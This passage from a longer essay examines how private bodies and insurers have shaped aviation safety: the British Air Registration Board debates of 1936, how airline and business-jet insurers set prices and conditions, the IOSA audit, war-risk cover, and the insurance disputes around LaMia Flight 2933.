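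Captain Frederick Guest, who spoke for the pilots, said that a pilot nominated by his employer would not dare to criticise the employer's aircraft, because he would lose his job. The government accepted this and agreed that the minister would choose the pilot.

### The argument over the insurers' seats

Supporters of the board mainly wanted to free aviation from the Air Ministry. Harold Balfour, who had served on Gorell's committee, argued that official control would hold back the development of private aircraft. To argue that the public would still be protected, the government's side relied heavily on the insurers. David Maxwell Fyfe argued that even a cynic should expect insurers to want sound construction, since they carried the risk. Lindsay Everard, another member of Gorell's committee, said the committee had seen the insurers' large say as a "very great protection for the public". Sir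 John Simon, the Home Secretary, extended the argument to operators and designers. If the board passed an unsafe aircraft, he said, the insurer would have to pay, the operator would lose money and the designer would lose his reputation.

Simon was right about the incentive, but it was weaker than he suggested. The same bill introduced compulsory insurance for harm to people and property on the ground, but limited liability to £25,000 for the heaviest aircraft (Hansard, 1936). If such an aircraft did £60,000 of damage to a village, the insurer would pay £25,000 and the victims would bear the rest. The compulsory insurance didn't cover passengers, so their safety mattered to an insurer only if the operator had bought separate cover for them or the aircraft.

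Insurers also had little basis for charging more for dangerous aircraft. Lord Strabolgi, speaking for Labour in the House of Lords, said that they had no proper statistics and didn't know the real risks. This is plausible, because the British register had only 1,782 civil aircraft in December 1936, according to the Press's *Civil Aviation in Britain* (1936), and few models can have crashed often enough to give a reliable accident rate.

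Insurers had good reason to want strict inspection because they lacked statistics, but for the same reason they had little special knowledge of what to inspect. Guest read the Commons a letter from the head of a pioneering aircraft insurance firm, who thought that any board controlling airworthiness would eventually have to rely on experienced pilots.

The Labour lawyer D.N. Pritt made the most direct attack. He said that if the three trades balanced one another, the only people left out were "the passengers, the public and the workers". He also doubted that they would balance, because constructors and operators would be clever enough to make the insurers "docile". Pritt didn't explain how, but operators and constructors were the insurers' customers, and an insurer who voted to ground a company's aircraft might lose that company's business to a more agreeable rival.

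Pritt's colleagues worried more about the constructors. George Benson pointed out that no government had ever let coal owners inspect their own mines. William Leach asked whether an employee of Imperial Airways, the state-subsidised airline, might certify his own firm's aeroplanes. Frederick Montague expected established manufacturers to be prejudiced against unfamiliar designs. Insurers were poorly placed to correct that prejudice because they had even less experience of new designs than of old ones.

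An insurer who was outvoted on the board could still refuse to cover an aircraft, because the board's certificate obliged nobody to insure it. Once insurance was compulsory, the owner would then have to find another insurer or put up a guarantee or deposit. This makes Pritt's prediction less worrying for the public, but it also suggests that the seats on the board gave insurers little power they didn't already have. Their main benefit from the board was probably a shared inspection service, towards which the government would pay up to about £12,000 a year for five years.

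Ministers defended the arrangement by comparing it with Lloyd's Register, whose governing body similarly included shipowners, shipbuilders and insurers. Sir Stafford Cripps, a former Solicitor-General, replied that there was "no analogy on earth" between the two. That was too strong, because since 1932 the government had delegated to Lloyd's Register some decisions about how heavily ships could be loaded. But a marine insurer who lost faith in Lloyd's Register could turn to the British Corporation, while an aircraft owner who needed a certificate from the board had no alternative. If the board's standards slipped, only the minister could take its powers away. Gorell himself warned the Lords that comparisons with ships and cars became misleading if taken too far.

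### Delegated powers and advice

The bill let the minister delegate administrative functions to the board, which would then act in the minister's place, and separately ask it for advice. Both the functions and the advice had to concern the design, construction and maintenance of aircraft. The Air Ministry would still investigate accidents. The minister had to put a draft of any delegation order before Parliament, where either House could block it. The minister could later revoke the order and make a new one.

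Lord Swinton, the air minister, told the Lords that the board would deal with the maintenance of aircraft and approve new ones designed for up to ten passengers. The Air Ministry would make the first judgment on larger aircraft, where a mistake could kill more people. The government compared this with shipping, where officials surveyed ships carrying more than about twelve passengers and left those carrying fewer to Lloyd's Register.

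The board started work on 1 April 1937 with a very small staff, according to *Lord Kings Norton and the Air Registration Board, Part 2* (1999). By early 1938 it could recommend changes to the regulations and had begun to examine prototypes, but only those weighing less than 10,000 pounds. That year it appointed Harold Roxbee Cox, an engineer from the government's aircraft research establishment at Farnborough, as its chief technical officer, according to Cranfield University's *Air Registration Board*.

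Much of the board's work was advisory. According to a 1948 New Zealand parliamentary paper, held by the National Library of New Zealand, the board recommended new British aircraft to the minister for certificates of airworthiness. It also supervised aircraft in service, dealt with the renewal of certificates and examined engineers for licences. The ministry still handled most other regulation directly. New Zealand, according to the paper, had no aircraft manufacturers and only two large operators, both state-owned, so a board that relied on separate trades to check one another would have made little sense there.

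The *Civil Aviation Act 1949* (1949) still distinguished between delegated and advisory functions, and let the board keep the fees for its delegated work. A British certificate also had much more force than one from UL. Under the act, the government could ban aircraft from flying without a certificate of airworthiness and punish offenders with a fine of up to £200 and six months in prison, whereas an American who ignored UL in 1922 lost only the chance to buy insurance from the association's members.

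Where the board had delegated powers, an owner legally had to follow its verdict. That obligation came from the state and had little to do with whether insurers would cover the aircraft. Parliament also went further than the American regulators who cited credit ratings, by letting a private company do part of the government's own certifying.

Pritt's prediction about the insurers is hard to test. Engineers did the technical work and the minister made the final decision on new aircraft, so a good or bad decision can't easily be traced to the four insurers.

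### The Civil Aviation Authority

The board lasted until a government inquiry of 1967 to 1969 recommended a single regulator for the economic, operational and technical sides of civil aviation. The *Civil Aviation Act 1971* created the Civil Aviation Authority, whose responsibilities included airworthiness. The minister appointed all of its six to twelve members, and the Act reserved no seats for insurers, constructors or operators.

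One entry in The National Archives' catalogue dates the transfer of the board's operational records to the Authority to 1972, but another, *Air Registration Board*, dates the transfer of its functions to 1973. According to the catalogue, the board was abolished because the inquiry wanted a single regulator. No failure by the board is mentioned, so its abolition is not evidence that the insurers had been docile.

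## How aircraft insurers price and condition cover today

Once governments took over aircraft certification, insurers no longer had to decide whether an aircraft was fit to fly, but they still decided whom to cover, at what price and on what terms. Those decisions mainly affect the premium for an airline, but for the owner of a business jet they can determine who flies the plane.

### An airline renewal, step by step

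Airlines buy insurance a year at a time, normally in a single policy that covers damage to their aircraft (hull cover) and their liability to passengers and people on the ground. About two-thirds of the world's airline insurance programmes renew in the last three months of the year, according to Insurance Insider's *Q4 airline renewals*.

No insurer can afford to insure a large airline alone. *Recent Developments in the Aviation Insurance Industry*, by Hayes, Flouris and Walker, puts the premiums airlines paid in 2003 at about $3 billion. The loss of one wide-bodied jet could cost two-thirds of that.

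A broker therefore divides the risk among many insurers. Harakas (1990), in *Aviation Insurance*, describes the process in London. The broker takes a short document called a slip to a lead underwriter, who negotiates the price and conditions and signs for a percentage of the risk. The broker then takes the slip to other underwriters until the signed shares reach 100%. The underwriters who sign after the leader normally accept the leader's conditions, because a policy with different conditions for each insurer would be unworkable. But they don't have to accept the leader's price, and brokers look for the cheapest acceptable offers to fill the slip.

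The price starts from the airline's size. Hayes and colleagues report that one major British airline was thought to pay 0.088% of its fleet's value for hull cover. For liability it paid $0.256 per 1,000 revenue passenger kilometres, a measure that counts each kilometre flown by each paying passenger. Suppose an invented airline, Meridian, pays the same rates on a $5 billion fleet and 50 billion passenger kilometres a year:

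hull: 0.00088 × $5 billion = $4.4 million

liability: 50 million × $0.256 = $12.8 million

Meridian's premium is $17.2 million. At its hull rate, insuring a $10 million aircraft costs $8,800 a year. Some African operators paid a rate of 20%, which would be $2 million a year for the same aircraft.

Underwriters group airlines by size, region and type of aircraft, calculate what each group has cost them, and then adjust each airline's rate for its own losses. A crash raises the premium for several years, but insurers don't try to recover the whole payout, since insurance would then be pointless. The increase can still be large. PropertyCasualty360 (2009) reported that premiums for 26 airlines renewing that December rose by 24% on average, but by only 9% when one airline that had suffered losses was excluded.

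The price also depends on where passengers or their families can sue. *Premium Influence (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2007) reports underwriter Michael Mahoney's estimates of the average liability award per passenger, which ranged from $150,000 where awards were lowest to $3.9 million in the United States. A crash that killed 150 people would cost $22.5 million at the lower figure and $585 million at the higher one, even if the aircraft, crew and chance of an accident were identical.

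Hayes and colleagues list safety information (crew training, maintenance, equipment and safety culture) last among the factors in the price of aircraft insurance because it probably affects the price least. Competition, the supply of capital and the cost of reinsurance, none of which an airline controls, probably affect it most.

### Why one safety improvement rarely earns a discount

An airline that installs a new warning system can't look up how much the system will save it on insurance premiums. Morton Lane, an American broker-dealer whom Rosenkrans quotes, wrote in 2003 that there was "no agreed-upon theoretical method" for pricing aviation risk.

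Some insurers give credit for safety. Nick Brown, the chief airline underwriter at Global Aerospace, told Rosenkrans that its pricing models included discounts for fleets with terrain and collision warning systems, as well as a more subjective view of an airline's safety culture. But Global Aerospace is only one of the insurers on a slip. If it holds 15% of Meridian's cover and cuts its price by 4%, the total premium falls by 0.15 × 4% = 0.6%, or about $103,000. The other insurers may give no credit, and ordinary market movements would hide a saving of that size.

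Insurers also have few accidents to learn from. John Brogan, who heads the United States Aircraft Insurance Group (USAIG), said in a webinar reported by NBAA (2020), the American business aviation association, that aviation lacked the millions of insured risks an insurer would need to tell whether one safety product had cut its losses by 0.5%. Car insurers have that many, which helps explain why they could offer a fixed discount for a tracking device.

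An airline's own loss record is also weak evidence of its safety. Paul Hayes told Rosenkrans that 90% of small airlines have no loss in any five-year period. A 2% chance of a loss each year would produce that figure (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). An airline with twice that risk, 4% a year, would still have no loss in five years about 82% of the time. Five years without a loss therefore does little to distinguish the two airlines. Underwriters still give an airline's losses more weight than anything else they know about it.

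One underwriter told Hayes and colleagues that if new equipment improved safety, the airline's losses would eventually show it. This is reasonable for a large airline, but a small one may go out of business after the crash that would have raised its premium. The Turkish charter company Birgenair went out of business after a 1996 crash that killed all 189 people on board.

Underwriters probably penalize airlines more for falling behind their peers than they reward them for moving ahead. They expect every airline in a group to have the standard equipment and may charge slightly more if one doesn't. They also look at airlines more closely in dangerous periods. In 2004, after suspected suicide bombers destroyed two Russian airliners, underwriters were reportedly considering charging Russian airlines more for war cover if they could not show good security.

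A lead insurer can also intervene directly, which happens mostly in countries with weak oversight. It hires an outside expert to review the airline, requires the airline to act on the findings, and may give notice of cancellation if it doesn't. This gives the expert's findings considerable force, but Brown acknowledged that many airlines his company turned away would find cover elsewhere, possibly at very high prices.

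### Compulsory insurance

An airline that mainstream insurers refuse may be able to get only a small policy from a local insurer. Governments in North America and Europe require more cover than that, so the airline can't fly there.

The law can also weaken an insurer's conditions. Harakas describes an American regulation, Part 205, that requires certain airlines to carry a minimum amount of liability cover. The insurer must pay up to that minimum even if the airline has broken the policy's terms, for example by using an unqualified pilot, unless the Department of Transportation has approved the exclusion. This protects victims, who had no say in who flew the aircraft. It also reduces the airline's incentive to follow the policy's terms and gives the insurer more reason to check the pilots beforehand.

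### Conditions for private and business pilots

Insurers get much more involved in general aviation, which covers private, business and other non-airline flying. In the early 1960s many corporate chief pilots refused to train in simulators because they thought their long experience was enough. Crews were crashing real aircraft during training, and insurers were paying for the crashes. Ed Williams, who chaired the Flight Safety Foundation's corporate advisory committee, told Rosenkrans that insurers made companies either use simulator training or accept very high premiums or no cover. By 2007, Williams said, a company that flew turbine-powered aircraft without such training was "effectively uninsurable".

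Insurers also persuaded many owners to use two pilots in aircraft that legally need only one. After a Gulfstream jet crashed at Aspen, Colorado, in 2001, Global Aerospace encouraged its clients to set stricter weather limits at mountain airports than those published. These accounts, which come from insurers and a safety committee's chairman, show insurers moving operators well beyond the legal minimum, but they don't show how many crashes the changes prevented.

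Business operators have few insurers to choose from. Business Aviation Insider's *Experts Offer Aviation Insurance Best Practices* (2021) counted fewer than 20 underwriters for business aircraft. These underwriters ask about individual pilots and may take a neatly completed form as a sign of professionalism.

Insurers usually control who flies through a pilot clause, which limits cover to named pilots or to pilots with specified licences, training and flying hours. In *Mobil Oil v. Reliance* (1971), a New York case that Harakas discusses, the policy required the pilot to have flown 50 hours in the same make and model of aircraft. The pilot had 32.2 when the aircraft crashed, and the court held that Mobil could not recover under the policy.

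Insurers have to word exclusions exactly, because courts interpret an ambiguous exclusion in the owner's favour. Several courts decided that a pilot could be "properly certified and rated" without a current medical certificate. Insurers also cannot exclude every flight that breaks a safety regulation. An Arizona court observed in 1976 that almost all crashes involve some violation, since even careless flying counts as a violation, so such a clause would leave owners with hardly any cover.

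### A breach that did not cause the crash

Under the rule that Harakas describes as the majority view in American courts in 1990, the insurer would not have had to pay even if Mobil's pilot had crashed because of a manufacturing defect that no amount of experience could have overcome. In *Hedges Enterprises v. Fireman's Fund* (1962), a New York court allowed an insurer to refuse payment for an unregistered aircraft without requiring any connection between the missing registration and the loss. A California court reached a similar result in 1980 over an aircraft that crashed while carrying marijuana, reasoning that the owner's rights came from the contract, which did not cover unlawful flights.

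A minority of courts, including some in Texas and Florida, required a causal connection between the breach and the crash. Statutes in Florida, Iowa and Nebraska required the same, and some legal authorities already considered this the modern trend.

The choice of rule affects how well a pilot clause works. Suppose a $2 million aircraft has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a year if an underqualified pilot flies it, and inexperience would cause half of those crashes. Under the majority rule, the owner's expected uninsured loss from using that pilot is 0.01 × $2 million = $20,000. Under the minority rule, it is $10,000. If a qualified pilot costs $15,000 more, the owner has a financial reason to hire one only under the majority rule.

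The majority rule also avoids disputes about why an aircraft crashed, which can be impossible to settle when nobody survives. But it can deny cover to an owner who miscounted a pilot's hours, even if the accident would have happened anyway. The minority rule is fairer to that owner but weakens the condition. Under either rule the aircraft can still take off, as the charter airline LaMia's Flight 2933 did in 2016.

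### Refunds for good practice

Some insurers pay for good practice instead of demanding it. Since 2013 USAIG has offered business operators a refund of 5% of their premium for each of three practices, provided they have a year without losses. AviationPros' *Business Aviation Safety Consortium Membership Now Accepted as a Safety Management Best-Practice* (2019) lists them:

- passing an outside audit of the operator's safety management
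- giving pilots simulator training twice a year in the model they fly
- using an approved programme to analyse recorded flight data across the fleet

An operator with a $200,000 premium can get back $10,000 for each practice and $30,000 for all three. USAIG pays only when the client has had no losses, so it can afford the refund without knowing how much each practice helps. The identical 5% for three such different practices suggests that it doesn't know. The refund is therefore consistent with Brogan's warning, in the NBAA webinar, that asking what discount a measure will earn makes little sense in aviation.

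Operators can get $10,000 from the insurer USAIG by joining the registry of the International Standard for Business Aircraft Operations (IS-BAO), which requires an external audit. In 2019 USAIG began to accept full membership of the Business Aviation Safety Consortium as an alternative. The consortium's founder said the operators on its standards board answered to all its members. The two bodies may be equally strict, but if one is easier, an operator can now choose it and get the same $10,000, much as bond issuers can choose among rating agencies.

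The body that promotes IS-BAO said about a third of registered operators reported significant insurance savings (Pierobon, 2013, *They've Got You Covered*). That body has an interest in saying so, and its figure implies that most operators did not report such savings.

### IOSA and its users

The equivalent audit for airlines is the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), which examines how an airline manages safety. It belongs to the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, and has 916 standards. In May 2026 the registry listed 449 airlines, including 94 that were not IATA members, according to IATA (2026). Several groups use the result:

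| User | What registration affects |
|---|---|
| IATA | Membership, since every member must stay registered |
| Other airlines | Codeshares, in which one airline sells seats on another's flights, as well as charters and leases of aircraft with crew |
| US, EU and Chinese regulators | Approval or oversight of foreign airlines, including codeshare partners |
| Insurers | Their general opinion of the airline, with no fixed discount |

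IOSA gets most of its force from the first three. Suppose Meridian makes $40 million a year from passengers who book through an American partner, and would lose that business if it lost its registration. It would spend a great deal to stay registered, whatever its insurers think. Insurers seem to add little to that pressure. In 2006 the broker Aon said it was unclear whether IOSA earned an airline any significant short-term credit on its premium.

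IATA cites accident rates as evidence that the audit improves safety. In 2025, registered airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights, and other airlines had 2.55. In 2023, no registered airline had a fatal accident or lost an aircraft. Since 2005, the accident rate of other airlines has been almost three times that of registered airlines.

These are large and lasting differences, but airlines aren't assigned to the audit at random. A well-run airline is more likely to apply and more likely to pass. Suppose the audit has no effect at all, well-run airlines have 0.8 accidents per million flights, and badly run ones have 3.0. If well-run airlines operate 92% of registered flights and 20% of the rest, the accident rates are:

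registered: 0.92 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 3.0 = 0.98

unregistered: 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 3.0 = 2.56

The 2025 rates could therefore look almost exactly the same even if the audit had no effect. More years of data don't solve this problem, because the same kinds of airline keep choosing to register. Comparing each airline's record before and after its first audit would be more informative, especially for airlines that took the audit only because IATA's membership rules required it. A late-1990s study by the insurer Skandia, described by Rosenkrans, has the same problem. Operators that had monitored their flight data for more than 14 years had the fewest hull losses, but early adopters were probably careful in other ways too.

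An insurer doesn't need to settle this question, because it only needs to predict which airlines will crash less. But it already knows an airline's size, region, aircraft and past losses. If those facts largely predict which airlines are registered, the audit gives an underwriter little new information for setting a premium. That could explain why an audit result can determine whether an airline gets a codeshare but barely affect its premium.

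In 2022 IATA began to tailor each audit to the airline and concentrate on the greatest risks. The 229 audits of this kind in 2025 found twice as many failures on average as conventional audits, although they checked fewer standards. This suggests that the new method is better at finding problems, and that the old one missed some at airlines that passed.

### How war cover disappeared in 2001

Unlike an audit or pilot clause, which affects one operator at a time, the insurers' notice of September 2001 affected nearly every airline at once. Insurers could do this because their standard policy excluded war, hijacking and terrorism, and a second clause restored cover for the airline's liability. They had once charged about 25% of the premium for that clause. Competition reduced the charge to 10% and then, in many cases, to nothing, according to Hayes and colleagues. Airlines had become used to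 getting very large amounts of cover almost free.

Representatives of Lloyd's and the London insurance companies met in the week after the attacks. They decided to cancel the second clause for everyone, because this was the only way they could reopen its terms. They replaced it with the $50 million version and added surcharges. Meridian, with 25 million passengers a year, would have paid $1.25 per passenger, or $31.25 million, plus 0.05% of its fleet's value, or $2.5 million. Together these are almost twice its ordinary premium. The changes raised the total insurance bill of the world's airlines for 2001 from an expected $1.85 billion to $4.93 billion.

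Lenders would not accept so little cover, and airlines could not get more from a competing insurer, though they usually can in an ordinary renewal. Governments provided the extra cover at first. Then five insurance groups, including AIG and Berkshire Hathaway, began to sell separate policies with limits that reached $1 billion or more. By late 2002 most airlines were paying a surcharge of $1 or less per passenger.

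*How aviation war risk cover survived the Middle East conflict intact* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that insurers' experience with Russia and Ukraine made them willing to negotiate premiums instead of issuing notices in the 2026 Middle East conflict. Days after the United States attacked Iran, underwriters meeting airlines at IATA's *Risk & Insurance Management (RIM) Forum* (2026) in London said they wanted to keep them flying as far as possible. A panel at the forum discussed the checks an airline should make before flying near a conflict, since accidental shoot-downs are the largest cause of war losses of commercial aircraft. Ukraine International Airlines had a process for these checks but had not fully carried it out before one of its aircraft was shot down.

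### How competition weakens conditions

Insurance prices move in a cycle. Heavy losses drive some insurers out and let the rest charge more. The higher prices then attract new capital, insurers compete for business, and prices fall again. Airline premiums have swung widely as a result:

| Year | Airline premiums |
|---|---|
| 1988 | $0.87 billion |
| 1990 | $0.55 billion |
| 1995 | $2.13 billion |
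| 1998 | $1.04 billion |
| 2001 | $4.93 billion |
| 2003 | $3.42 billion |
| 2013 | under $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | about $1.65 billion |

The figures up to 2003 come from Hayes and colleagues. The next is a forecast by the broker Willis, reported in Insurance Journal (2013), and the last is an estimate by the insurer Starr, published by another broker, Gallagher (2025). Starr's figure is net and leaves out war cover, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the swings are far larger than those differences.

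Premiums halved between 1995 and 1998, but flying is unlikely to have become twice as safe in three years. Better safety explains some of the later declines. In 2011 losses were at a six-year low, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Passenger numbers had risen by 16% and premiums had fallen by 1%, so airlines paid about 15% less per passenger. But according to the same report, insurers' abundant capital was also likely to push premiums down further.

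Aircraft owners can more easily refuse an insurer's conditions when cover without them is cheap. Suppose an insurer quotes a jet owner $200,000 on condition that the pilots take extra training that costs $60,000. If another insurer offers the same cover for $210,000 without the condition, the owner will probably pay the extra $10,000 and skip the training. If the only alternative costs $300,000, the owner saves $40,000 by accepting the condition, even after paying for the training.

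Business aviation insurance was in the expensive part of its cycle around 2020. American general aviation insurers lost about $700 million between 2016 and 2020, according to Milliman's *US general aviation admitted market summary 2023 statutory financial results*. About a third of aircraft insurers left the market, a speaker told the NBAA webinar. Eric Donofrio, an underwriter at AXA XL, said the remaining insurers were enforcing standards for now and might become more flexible once they were profitable again. By 2023 they were making $343 million a year. If Donofrio was right, the strictness of an operator's conditions depended partly on insurers' recent losses, whether or not its flying had become riskier.

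Aviation offers some support for Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument that competition rewards insurers for finding cheap precautions. Pierobon reports that strong competition led several insurers to offer safety help, hoping to keep clients longer. Global Aerospace, for example, ran seminars on preventing accidents, but clients could skip them and keep their cover. Insurers also rarely have the data to prove that a precaution saves more than it costs, so cutting the price is an easier way to win business.

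### The market in 2025 and 2026

Airline insurers' estimated losses were close to $3 billion by the middle of 2025, according to Marsh's *Aviation insurance*, far more than the previous year's premiums. Yet only one major insurer had left the market, and premiums rose by less than insurers wanted. Airlines without recent losses still received competing offers.

War cover became cheaper despite a huge loss. Russia kept about 400 Western-owned aircraft after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in mid-2025 the High Court in London ruled that the leasing companies' war policies covered the loss of these planes. According to *Airline Insurance Market Renewal Outlook* (Hemingway and Wadhams, 2026), prices rose briefly, then fell as new insurers with no old claims to pay undercut the established ones. Insurance Insider reported that in October 2026 buyers of war cover hoped for further price cuts of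 10% to 15%.

For ordinary hull and liability cover, many insurers were seeking increases averaging about 25% that autumn, and several wanted 50% or more from American airlines. Airlines with strong records could expect increases only in the low double digits. But much of the general increase had little to do with airlines' safety performance. At the IATA forum in March, underwriters had said that the number of incidents was not generally rising but the cost of settling them was. *Aviation Insurance Market Update* (Howell, 2025) put the average hull claim 60% above its pre-pandemic level. American airlines faced the largest increases partly because American courts award passengers large sums.

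Gallagher's *Airline Insurance Update Q2 2026* (2026) describes insurers' views of the same airlines' risk as notably inconsistent, so a broker can look for an insurer with a more favourable view. Some insurers that share policies with a lead insurer were taking smaller shares or withdrawing, so an airline with a poor record had fewer insurers to choose from.

Marsh's *Aviation Insurance* (2026) reported that general aviation cover was still generally cheap in the middle of the year and capital was plentiful, though insurers had become more cautious about American operators. General aviation policies also contain insurers' most detailed conditions about pilots and training. If the pattern of 2020 works in reverse, an operator who dislikes those conditions now has a better chance of finding an insurer who will drop them.

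## LaMia Flight 2933: conditions of cover that did not stop a flight

An airline can keep its policy and ignore the conditions instead of looking for a more lenient insurer. The insurers of LaMia, a Bolivian charter airline, say it did this in November 2016.

On 28 November a LaMia aircraft left Santa Cruz de la Sierra in Bolivia, taking the Brazilian football club Chapecoense to a South American cup final in Medellín, Colombia. It ran out of fuel and crashed near the city, killing 71 of the 77 people on board. Colombia's aviation authority concluded that the aircraft had carried too little fuel for the route and that LaMia had not prepared properly for an international flight, according to Rápido no Ar's *Falta de combustível foi causa da tragédia da Chapecoense, diz relatório final*. The trouble began 40 minutes before the crash, and the pilots knew about it.

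The later insurance disputes concerned the premium, the destination and the passengers, so the insurers can't claim to have foreseen the cause of the crash. But the aircraft would not have taken off if anyone had enforced the conditions the insurers describe.

### From a Bolivian insurer to London

A Brazilian Senate inquiry collected the companies' accounts, including a letter from Aon UK (2020), the British arm of the insurance broker Aon, explaining how LaMia's insurance was arranged. LaMia used a Bolivian broker, Estratégica, to buy its policy from the Bolivian insurer Bisa. Bisa passed the risk through Aon's Argentine and British companies to a group of reinsurers in London, led by Tokio Marine Kiln.

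But the inquiry's rapporteur, Senator Izalci Lucas, says in *Retrospectiva CPI da Chapecoense* that LaMia always negotiated directly with Aon UK and that the two Bolivian companies merely acted on Aon's behalf. Aon replies that it worked only for Bisa's side and had no legal relationship with LaMia.

The smaller reinsurers knew very little about the airline. Chubb (2021) told the Senate that it had taken 1.125% of the risk for a premium of $1,125, and that Tokio Marine had sent it no information about the reinsurance. That premium could hardly have paid for Chubb's own investigation of LaMia.

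LaMia also had no independent lender or leasing company to insist on better cover the way the banks did in 2001. It leased the aircraft from the businessman Ricardo Albacete. According to Lucas, Albacete and his daughter Loredana still ran the airline and never received rent. LaMia did not insure the aircraft itself, which was worth an estimated $4.8 million.

### How the limit fell to $25 million

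Until January 2016 LaMia had a policy with a liability limit of $300 million. Aon says the policy covered only risks on the ground and would have paid nothing for passengers killed in flight. Lucas says LaMia asked for full flight cover in July 2015, when Bolivia licensed it as a charter airline, and could fly charters from August. If Aon is right, LaMia held a Bolivian licence for five months without cover for passengers in flight.

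LaMia missed a premium payment in September 2015, and its policy ended on 5 January 2016. Loredana Albacete described the airline's problem to Aon that spring: it couldn't fly without insurance, and it couldn't pay for insurance without flying. In April LaMia paid its arrears, and Aon obtained prices for reinsuring a new policy:

| Date in April 2016 | Liability limit | Other cover | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
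| 5 April | $300 million | None | $360,000 (rough estimate) |
| 6 April | $50 million | Damage to the aircraft | $333,780 |
| 6 April | $50 million | None | $120,000 |
| 8 April | $50 million | War | $132,000 |
| 8 April | $25 million | War | $125,000 |

LaMia chose the last option. Halving the limit saved the airline $7,000 and reduced the possible compensation by up to $25 million, or about $325,000 for each person on the flight that crashed.

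Aon says LaMia asked for $25 million of cover because it understood that the local authority required that much. Aon warned LaMia in writing that this was low for an aircraft with so many seats. Lucas says Aon's broker was the first to suggest going below $300 million, and that the brokers, insurer and reinsurers all knew what flights LaMia was planning when they agreed to the policy. Both say Loredana Albacete asked for the final cut from $50 million to $25 million. Cost seems to have driven the decision, and no broker, insurer or reinsurer refused to sell the policy.

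In Europe, an operator like LaMia would have needed at least $165 million of cover, more than six times LaMia's limit, according to Atlas Magazine's *Aircraft crash of the Brazilian team* (2016). Similar European charter airlines usually bought $750 million. An early estimate put the cost of the crash at nearly $250 million, ten times LaMia's limit. Aon says LaMia bought the cheapest policy that met Bolivia's requirements. If so, the legal minimum did determine how much cover LaMia bought, but Bolivia had set that minimum low. If Bolivia had required $50 million, LaMia would have paid another $7,000 a year.

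### What the parties dispute

The new policy excluded flights to Colombia and Peru. Aon says the reinsurers considered Colombia especially risky and would cover flights there only with their prior agreement. In May 2016 LaMia asked about taking a football team to Medellín, and Tokio Marine agreed to cover only that flight.

The victims' American lawyers, Podhurst Orseck (2021), say instead that the insurers withdrew the exclusion altogether that month. They add that the insurers knew of and approved earlier flights to Colombia, and that LaMia had flown Chapecoense to Barranquilla, Colombia, a month before the crash. The two sides may be interpreting the same exchange in May differently.

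Lucas reports LaMia's own version, which falls between these. Estratégica had told the airline that it only had to give notice before each flight. Loredana Albacete repeated this advice to Aon in September 2016, and Aon's broker did not comment on it. But Aon says it first heard of the Chapecoense flight after the crash. If LaMia gave no notice to anyone, the flight had no cover even on LaMia's reading, and the families' case would then depend on the exclusion having ended in May.

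Aon also says LaMia had to tell the reinsurers whenever it carried a sports team, because they were reluctant to cover high-profile teams as standard. LaMia had notified them before, though not always candidly. In January 2016 it compared one of Paraguay's two most popular clubs to a college team, and Estratégica corrected it. Lucas replies that by April everyone involved knew football teams were LaMia's main business. His point is a fair criticism of the reinsurers' surprise, but it doesn't show that they had agreed to cover the team on Flight 2933.

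The third dispute is about unpaid premiums. López-Oliva, Vargas-Chaves and Alarcón-Peña (2025), in *El siniestro aéreo del Chapecoense y los problemas derivados*, write that Bisa's policy had been suspended for non-payment since October 2016. Tokio Marine also says that premiums were overdue. Yet when the reinsurers reserved their right to refuse the claim on 1 December 2016, the reasons Aon records were Colombia and the football team. An unpaid premium would have been a simpler reason. That the reinsurers didn't give it helps the families' case a little, although three days after the crash they may not yet have checked the accounts.

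### Who could have stopped the flight

Bolivia's civil aviation authority, the DGAC, had already grounded the same aircraft that year. In January Bisa told the DGAC that it had suspended LaMia's cover because of unpaid premiums. On 11 January, six days after the policy ended, the DGAC suspended LaMia's certificate and grounded the aircraft. LaMia did not get a new policy until it paid its debt in April.

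Before the crash, Bisa gave the DGAC no such warning, according to the inquiry's final report as described by The Brazilian Report (2022). If premiums were indeed overdue, the insurer, the regulator, the aircraft and the reason for suspending cover were the same as in January. The DGAC had shown then that it would act on a notice, although grounding LaMia in January was less disruptive than stopping a team on its way to a final would have been, because on Aon's account the airline wasn't flying passengers commercially at the time.

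A condition of cover stops a flight only if someone who can ground it learns that the cover no longer applies. The DGAC had that power, but a certificate for LaMia's policy would have shown cover until April 2017. López-Oliva and colleagues say Bolivian authorities had authorised at least eight LaMia flights to Colombia despite the exclusion.

Colombia could have refused the flight too. Its Commercial Code requires airlines to back their liability with insurance, a bank guarantee or a deposit, but López-Oliva and colleagues leave open how far the authorities at either end of a route must check the cover. They argue that officials should confirm that a policy covers the particular flight, because a certificate proves only that a policy exists.

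Air traffic controllers were in a worse position to check, because a flight plan gives the route and the fuel but not the exclusions in an insurance policy. Bolivia's air traffic service and the control tower at Medellín's airport were named at a Senado Federal hearing among those who might share responsibility for the disaster. But once the tower was handling the aircraft, refusing it permission to land for lack of insurance would only have added to the danger.

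Chapecoense, which hired the aircraft, could have asked for the policy before signing, but a charter customer might demand little. Aon reviewed LaMia's earlier contract with the Bolivian club The Strongest and found that it required only as much cover as the local authorities did. A club that relies on the authorities in this way gains no protection from an exclusion they haven't read. Aon says it never received the Chapecoense contract.

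Brazil's civil aviation agency refused to let LaMia fly the team directly from Brazil to Medellín, so the team boarded LaMia's aircraft in Bolivia.

### Why insurers may keep quiet

An insurer has little reason to report a client that has stopped paying if the insurer is no longer liable. Suppose an airline owes its insurer $30,000 and has a 50% chance of paying if it keeps flying. Reporting the airline would ground it and cost the insurer an expected $15,000. If the insurer owes nothing for a crash in the meantime, it does better by not reporting the airline.

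Now suppose the insurer remains liable until it tells the regulator, and the airline has a 0.1% chance of a $25 million crash before it pays. Keeping quiet then has an expected cost of 0.001 × $25 million = $25,000. This is more than the $15,000, so the insurer reports the airline. Lucas applied a similar principle in the final report, arguing that Bisa must assume LaMia's liabilities because it had not warned the regulator. The inquiry's evidence does not show that Bisa kept quiet for the financial reason in this example, and in January it had reported LaMia promptly.

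Until 1990, Colombian insurers had to notify a customer who missed a payment. A law passed that year made the policy end automatically, with only a warning printed on its cover. Colombia's Constitutional Court upheld the change in 1999, partly on the ground that insurers shouldn't have to cover risks they haven't been paid to cover. López-Oliva and colleagues accept that this is fair between insurer and airline, but object that passengers have no way of knowing whether the airline has paid. LaMia's policy was Bolivian, so the Colombian law didn't govern it, but the objection applies equally.

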